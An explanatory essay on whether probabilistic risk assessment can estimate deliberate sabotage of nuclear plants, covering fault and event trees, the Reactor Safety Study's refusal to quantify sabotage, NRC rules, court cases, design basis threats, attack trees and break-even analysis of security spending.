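# Estimating the probability of deliberate sabotage and misuse

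## Fault trees, event trees and deliberate acts

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the risk of a complex installation, such as a nuclear power plant. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Engineers developed the method for equipment failures and operator mistakes. It is less settled whether PRA can also estimate the likelihood of deliberate acts. These include sabotage, which is meant to damage a nuclear facility or cause a harmful release, and misuse of AI, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The nuclear industry faced this problem first, so this section begins with its methods.

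### From small failures to a number

The idea of PRA is older than the tools for doing it. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces it to a 1953 memorandum from the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for American weapons. The director reasoned that a disaster is the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so engineers could study each link separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, the failure records did not suit the statistical method, and the people who understood statistics did not understand reactors. The nuclear industry made progress in the 1960s, when it adopted fault trees, diagrams that engineers had used in the Minuteman missile programme.

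The first full-scale PRA was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took some 60 people three years. His team had to estimate the risks rather than measure them, because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants then running had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity.

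*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists the three questions a PRA answers: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The analysis starts from an initiating event, the first failure or disturbance in an accident sequence, such as a coolant pipe breaking or the plant losing its connection to the electricity grid. Analysts usually state the event's frequency per year.

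An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and runs forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. One fork is whether the emergency cooling starts, and a later one is whether the containment building holds. Each path through the forks is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. Adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in severe damage to the reactor core gives the core damage frequency, one of the main figures in American reactor regulation.

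For a safeguard with many parts, the probabilities at the forks come from a fault tree, a diagram that runs backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The NRC's *Fault tree handbook* describes this as a deductive method, in which the analyst supposes that the safeguard has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. AND gates and OR gates connect the branches. An AND gate passes a failure upward only when everything below it has failed, while an OR gate needs just one failure. A pump that stops if its motor burns out or its valve sticks has an OR gate beneath it. If the motor fails 4 times in 1,000 demands and the valve 6 times in 1,000, the pump fails just under 10 times in 1,000. Two pumps that can each cool the reactor alone meet at an AND gate, because cooling stops only when both are out.

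An imaginary plant shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that the initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, and that each of two redundant pumps fails once in 100 demands. The event tree has three outcomes:

| After the initiating event | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First pump runs | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First pump fails, second runs | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

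The last line is the accident figure, 1 in 100,000 a year. The great attraction of PRA is that engineers can get a figure for an event nobody has seen, using inputs they can check against ordinary operating records.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure does not change the other's chance of failing. Pump failures are often not independent, because the same technician may have serviced both pumps incorrectly, or both may be in a room that floods. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several redundant components. If one pump failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. The accident figure then rises roughly tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

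Common causes of failure are easy to overlook. Wilson (2003), in *Combating Terrorism*, describes a risk analyst who assessed a series of dams on one river for an insurance company without considering that the failure of one dam might bring down the others. But once analysts know of such a link, they can add it to the tree and estimate its rate from experience, as they do for any other failure.

### Frequency and degree of belief

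The figures in the example mix two meanings of probability, and much of the argument over sabotage depends on the difference between them. One failure in 100 demands is an observed frequency if engineers have started such pumps thousands of times and counted the failures. A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim, given what they know. Two analysts with different knowledge can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event without either having miscounted.

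Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs to represent both chance and incomplete knowledge. Siu and colleagues explain the distinction with a pump. How many times it fails in a series of trials is a matter of chance. Its underlying failure rate is fixed but unknown, and it stays somewhat uncertain even after the trials, because another series could have produced a different count. Analysts therefore assign a degree of belief to each of a range of possible rates.

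They treat the whole plant in the same way. In an illustration by Siu and colleagues, the analyst is 90% sure that the core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, because the high values pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so the figure it uses is already a summary of the analyst's uncertainty.

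Nobody could observe the average interval that a small frequency implies. For an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, that interval is 10,000 years, which Siu and colleagues call a theoretical concept. The frequency is still useful for calculating the chance of an event over a given period. If events occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the frequency per year. For the imaginary plant, with λ at 1 in 100,000, the chance of an accident in 40 years is about 1 in 2,500.

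For accidents, these beliefs can be checked against experience with components. Past failures of one pump are evidence about another if the two are similar enough to treat as statistically interchangeable. Siu and colleagues hold that this is roughly true of components but not of whole plants, which differ too much in design and operation. They report a comparison of five types of safety system in which PRA estimates agreed reasonably well with operating records for four; there were too few data on the fifth. They also note that early PRAs took some initiating-event frequencies from expert judgement, and that these estimates erred on the side of caution, since they later proved higher than the statistics.

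There are far fewer cases of sabotage to count, so anyone who thinks a probability must rest on an observed frequency will conclude that there is no number to report. Someone who accepts degrees of belief can always produce a number, but then has to show that it rests on enough knowledge to justify a decision.

### A saboteur at the same plant

Suppose a saboteur can cause the initiating event and disable both pumps in one operation. The attack probability, *a*, is the chance per year that someone attempts a given attack, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For small values, the yearly frequency of the harm from sabotage is *a* × *s*. If one attempt in ten succeeds, one attempt in 10,000 years gives a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as the whole accident figure. At one attempt in 1,000 years, sabotage would be ten times as likely as an accident to cause the harm.

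This calculation does not depend on the reliability of the pumps. If the owners install a third pump that has the same failure rate and fails independently of the others, the accident figure falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million. But if the saboteur can disable the third pump as easily as the other two, the sabotage figure does not change. At a rate of one attempt in 10,000 years, the plant's total risk therefore falls by only about half.

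The decisive attack probability is also very hard to observe. A fleet of 100 such plants would take a century to accumulate 10,000 years of operation, with only about one attempt expected in that time, assuming attackers' motives and means stayed the same.

In 1975 Wilson reviewed a risk study of a planned terminal for liquefied natural gas tankers near a major city on the American west coast. A gas company had paid $1.5 million for the study, which calculated a risk of 10⁻³⁵ but left out sabotage and terrorism. It is hard to see how anyone could reach such a figure except by multiplying many small probabilities as though they were independent, and almost any allowance for a deliberate attack would be far larger. Wilson told a director of the company to rethink the conclusions.

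The example shows how deliberate acts differ from accidents. The most basic difference is that an attack starts with a decision. A pump's failure rate depends on its design, age and maintenance, and similar pumps fail at similar rates. The decision to attack depends on what a particular person or group wants and believes, so one group's restraint is weak evidence about what the next will do. The attacker also chooses when to act. A failure rate of one in 100 demands is an average over good and bad days, and it means little if the attacker can wait for a day when one pump is already under repair.

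Deliberate acts also join failures that the tree treats as independent. As Wilson puts it, separate safeguards make their probabilities of failure multiply, but human intervention can couple them. Sabotage resembles a common-cause failure such as a flood, except that a flood disables whatever equipment is in its way, while a saboteur looks for the equipment whose joint failure does the damage. An accident analysis can therefore most understate the probabilities of the sequences it rates least likely. Wilson expected terrorists to search for such rare, high-consequence combinations of failures and so make them less rare.

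Finally, attackers respond to defences. A new fence might lead an adaptive adversary, an attacker who observes the defences and changes plan, to give up, recruit an employee, or switch targets. Both *a* and *s* therefore depend on the defences, and the analyst cannot work out the benefit of the fence while holding either of them fixed. Analysts who study accidents can test an improvement by altering one branch of the tree and leaving the others alone, because a hazard such as an earthquake does not change when the owner reinforces a wall.

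### What survives

These objections concern the probabilities and leave the logic of the tree intact. In the imaginary plant, harm requires the initiating event and the failure of both pumps, whether the cause is wear, a flood or a person. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures sufficient for the unwanted event. A list of these sets shows a plant's owners what they have to protect and where another barrier would give an attacker one more thing to defeat. Wilson similarly thought event trees were much harder to apply to terrorism than to accidents, but expected the understanding of the system they provide to be useful for both.

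Siu and colleagues point out that analysts may leave out scenarios they consider unimportant for the decision at hand. An accident tree may therefore omit a combination of failures because it would almost never happen by chance, even though a saboteur might try to cause it. Anyone who reuses the tree for security work has to put such combinations back.

The American nuclear industry normally leaves deliberate acts out of PRA. The American standard for reactor PRAs expressly excludes sabotage and terrorism from its scope. An appendix to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) also omits sabotage from its list of hazards that analysts should consider for a reactor, though the list includes frost, avalanches, meteorite strikes and mussels in the water intake.

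Specialists handle the missing attack probability in four main ways. Some decline to estimate it, as Rasmussen's team did for sabotage in 1975. Others assume that someone attempts the attack and calculate the risk on that assumption, which is called the conditional risk. A third group uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities. A fourth group models the attacker, as in adversarial risk analysis, which derives attack probabilities from the attacker's aims and beliefs and treats those as uncertain too.

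## The refusal to quantify sabotage in the Reactor Safety Study

Many people asked Norman Rasmussen's team to cover sabotage in the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). In the final version, which the NRC published in October 1975, the team explained that it had not fully done so because it had found "no convincing way" to estimate the probability of sabotage "directed at any target". If the team was right, nobody could convincingly estimate the probability of an attack on a dam or a chemical works either.

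The Reactor Safety Study discussed sabotage again in two later chapters. After covering earthquakes, tornadoes, floods, aircraft crashes and flying turbine fragments, it said that no comprehensive method existed for estimating the probability of sabotage, which made the level of protection all the more important. Its conclusions listed sabotage among its model's remaining uncertainties, along with how well builders had followed the earthquake rules and whether two reactors could represent a hundred.

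Although the Reactor Safety Study did not quantify the probability of successful sabotage, it concluded that the probability appeared to be low and would probably fall further. It said that nuclear plants have inherent features that make successful sabotage difficult, and that regulators had recently tightened security and were considering further measures. Plants also seemed much less susceptible than most other civil or industrial targets. According to the study, the worst sabotage would probably do no more harm than the worst accident it had analyzed, and most acts of successful sabotage would do far less.

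The draft had taken much the same position, and eight commenters objected: the American Physical Society's study group on reactor safety, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Resources for the Future, the National Intervenors, the group Pollution and Environmental Problems, R. Keller, Amory Lovins and Richard E. Webb. They asked for an evaluation of how susceptible plants were to sabotage and what the consequences might be. An analyst can study both without knowing how often saboteurs will strike, so the request was fairly modest. In an appendix to the final report, the team replied that it had examined the matter further. It set out the conclusions above but gave no calculation for any of them.

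### No worse than the worst accident

In place of a probability for sabotage, the Reactor Safety Study made a claim about its consequences and supported it with a physical argument. Nearly all the radioactivity in a reactor stays inside the fuel unless the fuel melts, and fuel melts only when it produces more heat than the plant can carry away. In a reactor core, this happens only if the cooling water escapes, or if a disturbance upsets the heat balance and the shutdown or cooling systems fail to compensate. A saboteur would have to cause one of these two conditions, which a broken pipe or an earthquake can also cause. The study already included core melts with very large releases, so its worst case should also cover the worst that a saboteur could do.

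The Reactor Safety Study estimated that its worst-case accident would cause about 3,300 early deaths, plus some 1,500 cancer deaths a year over a period of roughly 10 to 40 years. It put the probability of such an accident at about one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

The argument is reasonable as a limit on the harm from a single reactor, but the team was inconsistent about its strength. The Reactor Safety Study states in its main chapters that sabotage is "not expected" to do more harm than the worst accident, but states in an addendum that it could not. The limit was also calculated for one reactor at a time, so attackers who damaged two reactors on the same site could exceed it. The study's event trees did not cover that case.

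The further claim, that successful sabotage would usually do only a small fraction of the maximum harm, is much weaker. In the accident calculation, the worst outcome is rare because it requires three unlikely conditions to coincide. The largest release follows somewhat fewer than one core melt in ten, the worst weather occurs less than a tenth of the time, and fewer than one in a hundred of the areas around the plants are densely populated. Multiplying these gives the worst outcome in less than one core melt in 10,000. This assumes that the accident, the weather and the population are independent, which they may not be if someone has chosen the time and place. If that choice ensured the worst weather and a dense population, only the size of the release would be left to chance, and the worst outcome could follow as many as one core melt in ten.

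A limit on the consequences of sabotage cannot replace an estimate of its risk. The Reactor Safety Study defined risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, and a limit on consequences gives no information about frequency.

### A missing method

The Reactor Safety Study accepted rough estimates of other risks, so its refusal to quantify sabotage did not come from a demand for precision. The team wrote that errors of a factor of ten or more were often tolerable for events as rare as nuclear accidents. Data on human error were so sparse that the team relied partly on subjective judgement. It assumed a 50% chance that a turbine fragment would go through the containment wall. It also assumed a 10% chance of a steam explosion when molten fuel fell into water, though it thought this second figure was too high.

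The Reactor Safety Study also estimated a risk from a single event, a 1975 fire that burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The study says there were too few data on such fires for a general statistical estimate. From an analysis of this one, it put the likelihood of a core melt from such a fire at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, about a fifth of its total for all other causes.

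The Reactor Safety Study could give rough figures for fires, turbine failures and earthquakes because it had evidence to base them on. Past turbine failures gave a rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and drawings showed where the fragments could go. For earthquakes, the team had geological estimates of how often the ground would shake. An inspection had also found possible deficiencies in about a tenth of the items checked, so the team gave each safety system a one-in-ten chance of failing in a severe earthquake. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful, but for sabotage the team had no starting figure to which it could apply such a margin of error.

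Commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, so the team inferred that such accidents happen less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. Using event trees and fault trees, it estimated that a core melt would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 20 times lower than that limit. The same record supports the same limit for sabotage, because no saboteur had caused a harmful release either. But there was no equivalent method for estimating the frequency of sabotage more precisely. On the record alone, successful sabotage could have been 20 times as frequent as an accidental core melt, or a thousand times rarer.

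It is therefore odd that the team called successful sabotage improbable. Almost all its reasons, from plant design to the new security rules, concern the chance that an attempt succeeds. Only the remark about easier targets concerns the attack probability. It suggests that a saboteur might prefer another target, but it doesn't estimate how many saboteurs there are.

"Low" also has to be relative to something. For a fleet of 100 reactors, a core melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is one core melt every 200 years. One successful act of sabotage every 200 years, anywhere in the country, would double that rate. The study gives no basis for judging whether successful sabotage would happen every 200 years or every 20,000.

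### What the headline figures left out

The study became known for comparing reactor accidents with other risks. It estimated that, with 100 plants running, an American's annual chance of being killed by a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also found that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times as likely as nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The summary charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

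Neither the estimates nor the uncertainty range includes sabotage. The NRC did not hide this, since the summary refers to accidents throughout and the main report explains the omission. But the summary also says that the results may help in deciding how far society should rely on nuclear power, and that decision depends on the risk from all causes. Anyone who uses the accident figure for this purpose in effect treats the risk of sabotage as zero. The team never claimed that it was zero, and the uncertainty range does not show readers that sabotage is missing.

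### From the study into regulation

Like the 1975 study, the NRC declined to quantify the risk of sabotage but still described it as low. It issued a policy statement on safety goals for nuclear plants in 1983 and a final version in 1986. One goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. The NRC left sabotage out of the goals, so a plant can meet them whatever its risk from sabotage. It explained that there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk", but in the next sentence it promised to do everything needed to keep the risk at its present, very low level.

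A court considered the refusal in a dispute over the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, where planners expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles by 2000. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions, including reactor licensing. Limerick's owner had produced a probabilistic risk assessment that covered fires and earthquakes but not sabotage. The NRC's staff accepted the omission, saying that analyzing sabotage was beyond the state of the art and that the extra risk from it lay within the uncertainties of the accident estimates.

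These two statements are hard to reconcile. An analyst cannot know that one quantity lies within another's margin of error without at least an upper limit on the first, and the staff had just said that the analysis was not possible.

A local group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged the omission. The NRC's appeal board replied that it knew of no principles for predicting sabotage the way one predicts the next high tide. The group offered evidence from Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who counted at least eleven acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981. Sholly argued that an assessment was therefore possible, but the board was not persuaded.

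In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the NRC on this point for two narrow reasons. Judges must defer most to an agency when it makes a scientific judgement at the limits of knowledge, and Limerick Ecology Action had proposed no workable method of assessing the risk. The court contrasted this with an earlier dispute over Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that had an accident in 1979. In that dispute, the NRC said it could not quantify psychological stress, but a licensing board agreed to consider it because the challengers had produced convincing evidence and the NRC's own staff admitted that others were measuring some of it.

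The court's ruling on sabotage was about the evidence in one case, and a challenger with a credible method of estimating the risk might have won. The court did not find that sabotage is impossible to estimate, and it said expressly that an agency cannot escape its duty to consider a risk merely by calling it unquantifiable. It acknowledged that the NRC seemed inconsistent, since the Limerick review had included earthquakes, whose probability was also uncertain, but it did not think this serious enough to overturn the decision. In the same judgment, the Third Circuit ruled against the NRC for refusing to consider design changes that would limit the harm from a severe accident. In that refusal, the agency had relied on a general policy statement without examining the plant.

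Judge Scirica dissented, arguing that the NRC had treated "meaningful" as if it meant "quantifiable" and had ignored a risk it had never found to be insignificant. He cited a policy the NRC itself had proposed in 1983, which recommended using the judgement of the best-qualified experts for earthquakes, sabotage and multiple human errors, expressed either as subjective probabilities or in words. He also pointed to testimony that European analysts had begun to include sabotage in PRA models, and to members of the NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety who had urged the staff to try. The majority was probably right that the challengers had not supplied a method, but Scirica's evidence suggests that the NRC had not tried very hard to find one.

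### The courts divide over terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, the question arose again, this time about terrorism. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a planned storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The NRC had declined to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review, partly because it could not determine the risk. The court rejected all of the NRC's reasons. It held that the agency could examine the likely kinds of attack and their environmental effects without putting a number on the probability.

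The Third Circuit ruled the other way in 2009, rejecting New Jersey's argument that renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence required a study of attacks by aircraft. The NRC had answered that terrorism was a security matter unrelated to the plant's ageing, and that an attack was too far removed from the expected results of renewing a licence. Courthouse News reported that Judge Roth found the risk of sabotage too small to call for environmental review and its effects no worse than those of a severe accident. Rasmussen's team had first used this comparison in place of an estimate 34 years earlier.

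The argument that an attack is too far removed from licensing drew on an earlier Supreme Court case about Mexican trucks. The Court had held that the Department of Transportation need not study the environmental effects of admitting the trucks, because the President, not the department, controlled their admission. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a legal commentary, argues that the NRC is in a different position. The NRC does not control terrorists, but it can affect how attractive a plant is as a target by deciding which plants run and under what conditions. If so, the attack probability depends partly on the regulator's own decisions.

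Before the Third Circuit ruled, the NRC had already decided to examine terrorism in its environmental reviews only within the Ninth Circuit's territory. The Department of Energy, which had lost a similar case there, chose to consider deliberate attacks in its reviews nationwide.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more latitude over the scope of environmental reviews, and an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations, including those on environmental review and security. Such changes affect whether the NRC must discuss an attack, but they do not provide a way to estimate its probability.

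### A ranking without a reliable frequency

While the NRC was telling the public that it had no measure of the risk, researchers were calculating one to compare changes to the design and operation of plants. In January 1986 the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a federal research centre in Washington State, ranked such changes by their effect on the frequency of core melts, including those caused by sabotage. The sabotage frequencies came from a model that combined existing PRAs, historical data, engineering judgement and studies of where in a plant someone could start a core melt.

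Such frequencies can be useful for ranking designs even when they are poor forecasts. Suppose attempts are equally frequent whichever design the owner chooses, and succeed 10% of the time against one design and 5% against another. The second design halves the risk whether attempts come once in 1,000 years or once in a million, because the frequency of attempts cancels out of the comparison.

The frequency of attempts no longer cancels out when the owner asks whether the better design is worth its price. At one attempt in 1,000 years, the improvement prevents 5 core melts in 100,000 years, as many as the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated would result from accidents. At one attempt in a million years, it prevents a thousandth as many. The ranking can also be wrong if attackers respond to the design, for example by moving from a newly protected area to a neglected one. The 1986 figures were therefore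 somewhat useful for deciding which changes to consider first, but they were very weak evidence of how often sabotage would melt a core.

### The case for refusing

Adding a guess to a better estimate can obscure what the estimate shows. Suppose an analyst starts with the accident figure of 1 in 20,000 and adds a sabotage figure that could lie anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. At the top of that range, the guess makes up about 95% of the total. An improvement that halved the risk of accidents would then lower the total by only about 2%, and might look like a waste of money. Reporting the two figures separately preserves what engineers know about pumps and pipes.

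Sholly's count of past incidents is not enough to estimate how often sabotage would cause a core melt. It lists eleven acts in eleven years, about one a year, and none of them melted a core. If the eleven were a fair sample, the share of such acts that end in a core melt could still be anything from zero to about 24%, at 95% confidence. At one act a year, a 24% share would mean a core melt about every four years, while a share of 1 in 10,000 would mean one every 10,000 years. The records of minor sabotage are consistent with both, and the people who commit it may have little in common with those who would try to cause a disaster.

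Publishing a low probability of attack could also make the estimate wrong. If attackers stay away because plants are well guarded, the probability is low partly because of the guards, and an official who cited it as a reason to employ fewer of them would make an attack more likely. The Reactor Safety Study sensibly turned from the probability of an attack to the level of protection, which inspectors can examine.

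These are good reasons for withholding a number, provided the refusal is consistent. An agency that cannot estimate the risk of sabotage cannot justify calling it very low, saying it falls within the margin of error of another estimate, or presenting the accident risk as the whole risk of a plant. The NRC and its advisers did all three at one time or another.

Refusing to quantify sabotage also has a practical drawback. At Limerick, the owner's risk assessment led to several changes in the plant's design during construction, but it left out sabotage and so could not prompt any changes to address it. A regulator still has to decide how many guards and barriers are enough, and in doing so it accepts some risk of sabotage without saying how large that risk is.

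## Assuming the attack and estimating the rest

The NRC declined to estimate how often saboteurs would strike, but it still had to tell plant owners how much protection was enough. It described an attacker and required each plant to show it could defeat that attacker. The analysis starts from the assumption that the attack is already under way, so nobody has to estimate how likely it is.

### The postulated attacker

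The NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the design basis threat as the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must protect against. The Congressional Research Service (2012) explains that it sets the maximum severity of attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel.

The NRC sets this threat for commercial power reactors and for fuel facilities that hold the most sensitive nuclear material, while the Department of Energy sets its own for nuclear weapons sites. The NRC follows intelligence on potential attackers and keeps most of its analysis secret. Each site's owner writes a defence plan, which the NRC reviews. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires the defence to work with "high assurance" but doesn't attach a number to that phrase.

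The design basis threat has been in the NRC's regulations since 1979. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the assumed attackers were a single team of three people, helped by an employee who supplied information but took no part in the assault. This had changed little since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists were unwilling to die. The September 2001 plot involved nearly 20 suicidal attackers.

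In 2005 Congress gave the NRC 12 factors to consider, including large attacks by several teams, help from several employees, and threats from the water and the air. The NRC's 2007 revision added attacks by more than one team from several directions. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revision covers attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air.

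### Effectiveness once an attack has begun

Security engineers commonly write the risk from an attack as:

risk = *a* × (1 − *E*) × *C*

Here *a* is the attack probability, *E* is the effectiveness of the protection system, and *C* is the consequence of a successful attack. The term 1 − *E* is the attacker's chance of success, written *s* in the earlier example of the imaginary plant. Setting *a* to 1 gives the conditional risk, which is the expected harm if someone attempts an attack.

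To be effective, guards have to reach the attackers before they finish and then defeat them. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a training course at Sandia National Laboratories, calls these steps interruption and neutralisation. Effectiveness is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation once the guards have interrupted the attack.

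Detection counts towards interruption only if it leaves the guards enough time to arrive. Suppose they need five minutes. The first sensor has a 50% chance of detecting the attackers when they still have eight minutes of work to do. The second has an 80% chance when they have six minutes left, and the third has a 99% chance when they have two. The third sensor adds nothing, because the guards would arrive too late. The attackers have a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of getting past the first two undetected, so the probability of interruption is 0.9.

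This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which would not hold if an employee switched off the alarms. Matter therefore has analysts study insiders separately, both those acting alone and those helping an outside team.

Analysts estimate neutralisation using expert judgement, simple calculations, computer simulations and exercises in which guards fight a mock attack. The course multiplies the probability of interruption from one model by the probability of neutralisation from another, but Matter's slides call this method "now-discredited" and say the course uses it only because the proper procedure is impractical in class. Both probabilities have to apply to the same attack, because a route that gives the guards little warning, for example, may also affect how many arrive in time to fight. Outside the classroom, analysts are supposed to write a detailed scenario and simulate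 it to estimate effectiveness directly.

Matter uses the lowest effectiveness on any route as the figure for the whole plant. A single poorly defended route determines the result of a security analysis because the analyst assumes that the attackers will find it. In an accident analysis, by contrast, each sequence contributes according to its frequency, so a very rare one hardly affects the total.

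### Trees without probabilities

Before analysts can study the routes, they need to know which parts of the plant an attacker would have to reach. To find them, they convert the plant's event trees and fault trees into models of sabotage, because sabotage leads to the same kinds of radioactive release as an accident (Williams, Clark and colleagues, 2023).

Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, describe the conversion. The analyst puts sabotage at the top of the tree, merges the various ways a pump can fail into one event, "pump disabled", and restores failures that the PRA omitted as too unlikely. The analyst also replaces matters of chance with fixed assumptions. For example, the analyst assumes that the plant always loses outside power, and that an operator action always succeeds if it meets a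 list of conditions, including enough time, prior training and no interference from the attackers, and always fails if it doesn't.

The analyst then removes any act that the attacker in the design basis threat could not carry out, and replaces each remaining event with the places where someone could cause it. Suppose the initiating event in the imaginary plant is the loss of outside power, the two pumps are in rooms A and B, and someone in room C can shut down both. Since the analysis assumes that the power is lost, an attacker has to reach either both A and B or only C. The owner can block both options by protecting C and one of the pump rooms. The analyst can thus use the tree to find a sufficient defence without using any probabilities, and the owner can choose the pump room whose protection costs less or interferes less with safe operation.

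Analysts had applied such methods to every American nuclear power plant by the early 1980s. The results can be more economical than the NRC's original guideline, which required owners to treat essentially all safety equipment as vital.

Some of the simplifications favour the defender. Varnado and Whitehead do not require analysts to assume that a pump is under repair during the attack, although an attacker might wait for such a day. They leave this problem to temporary measures, such as protecting a different area during the repair. Another simplification may overstate the consequences of sabotage. Cohn, Sandt and colleagues point out in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification* that security analysis assumes sabotage of any vital area leads to imminent core damage, and does not examine what would happen next.

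Attack trees extend the method by including what each step requires of the attacker. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of achieving it branch out below through the same AND and OR gates. Analysts give each step a property such as its cost, the time it takes or the skill it needs. The attacker has to pay for every step under an AND gate but can choose the cheapest option under an OR gate.

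Suppose one route costs an attacker $50,000, and another requires two steps that cost $20,000 and $40,000. If the defender raises the cost of the first route to $200,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to the second route. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, an attack tree can represent this switching, but only among the routes the analyst has thought of.

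### How likely the attack would have to be

Whether a better defence is worth its price still depends on how often attacks occur. Break-even analysis calculates how likely an attack would have to be for the improvement to pay for itself, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks actually occur.

Suppose that a successful attack would cause a loss of $10 billion, and that an upgrade costing $1 million a year would give the guards a better chance of winning:

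| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of interruption | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of neutralisation | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Effectiveness | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Attacker's chance of success | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Expected loss per attempted attack | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

The upgrade saves an average of $900 million per attempted attack. At $1 million a year, it pays for itself if the chance of an attempted attack is above about 1 in 900 a year. In general, the break-even attack probability is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the gain in effectiveness.

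The owner only needs to judge whether the probability of an attack is above or below 1 in 900. An owner who is confident that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 can reject the upgrade. If the range is 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, the calculation does not show whether to upgrade.

The result also depends on how attackers respond. If the upgrade helps on only one route and the plant's effectiveness on another is 0.75, the attackers will take the other route. Their chance of success then falls only to 0.25, and the upgrade needs an attack probability of about 1 in 300 to pay for itself. Deterrence increases the upgrade's value. At one attempt in 1,500 years, the upgrade prevents an average loss of $600,000 a year, which is less than it costs. But if it also halves the frequency of attempts, the benefit rises to about $1.2 million. The benefit to the country would be smaller if the deterred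 attackers attacked somewhere else instead.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied break-even analysis to the increase in American government spending on homeland security after September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and greater public vigilance had already halved the risk, and that the new spending had removed another 45% of the original risk. If a typical successful attack costs $100 million, the new spending pays for itself only if there would otherwise be at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The threshold falls to about 33 a year for attacks as costly as the London bombings of 2005, which they put at no more than $5 billion, and to about one a year for attacks like those of September 2001, which they put at $200 billion.

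Mueller and Stewart assume the 45% and consider it generous, but their conclusion about small attacks hardly depends on it. Even if the new spending had removed the whole risk, it would have had to prevent 750 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses, to break even. The size of the loss matters much more. For a nuclear explosion in Manhattan that caused $5 trillion in damage, the break-even frequency is only one attack every 30 years.

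Break-even analysis is therefore most convincing when the answer is absurd, as with four attacks a day. We can't tell from the historical record whether terrorists would have set off a nuclear bomb once in 30 years without the extra spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that people who think this is likely should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism in particular, rather than on protection in general.

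### Comparisons that need the missing number

When *a* is set to 1, the risk of sabotage can't be compared with the risk of accidents. The attacker's 28% chance of success is a probability per attack, while the *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1 in 20,000 is a frequency of core melts per reactor-year. Converting the first into the second requires the number of attacks per year, which the method leaves out.

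Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues faced this problem in their 1986 ranking of plant designs, *A Ranking of Sabotage/Tampering Avoidance Technology Alternatives*. They used records of past incidents instead of results from design basis threat assessments because of the "lack of frequency information". For sabotage in which someone both starts an accident and disables safety equipment, they estimated a core melt frequency of 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This is four times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for accidents, but it is based on a single act at a test reactor.

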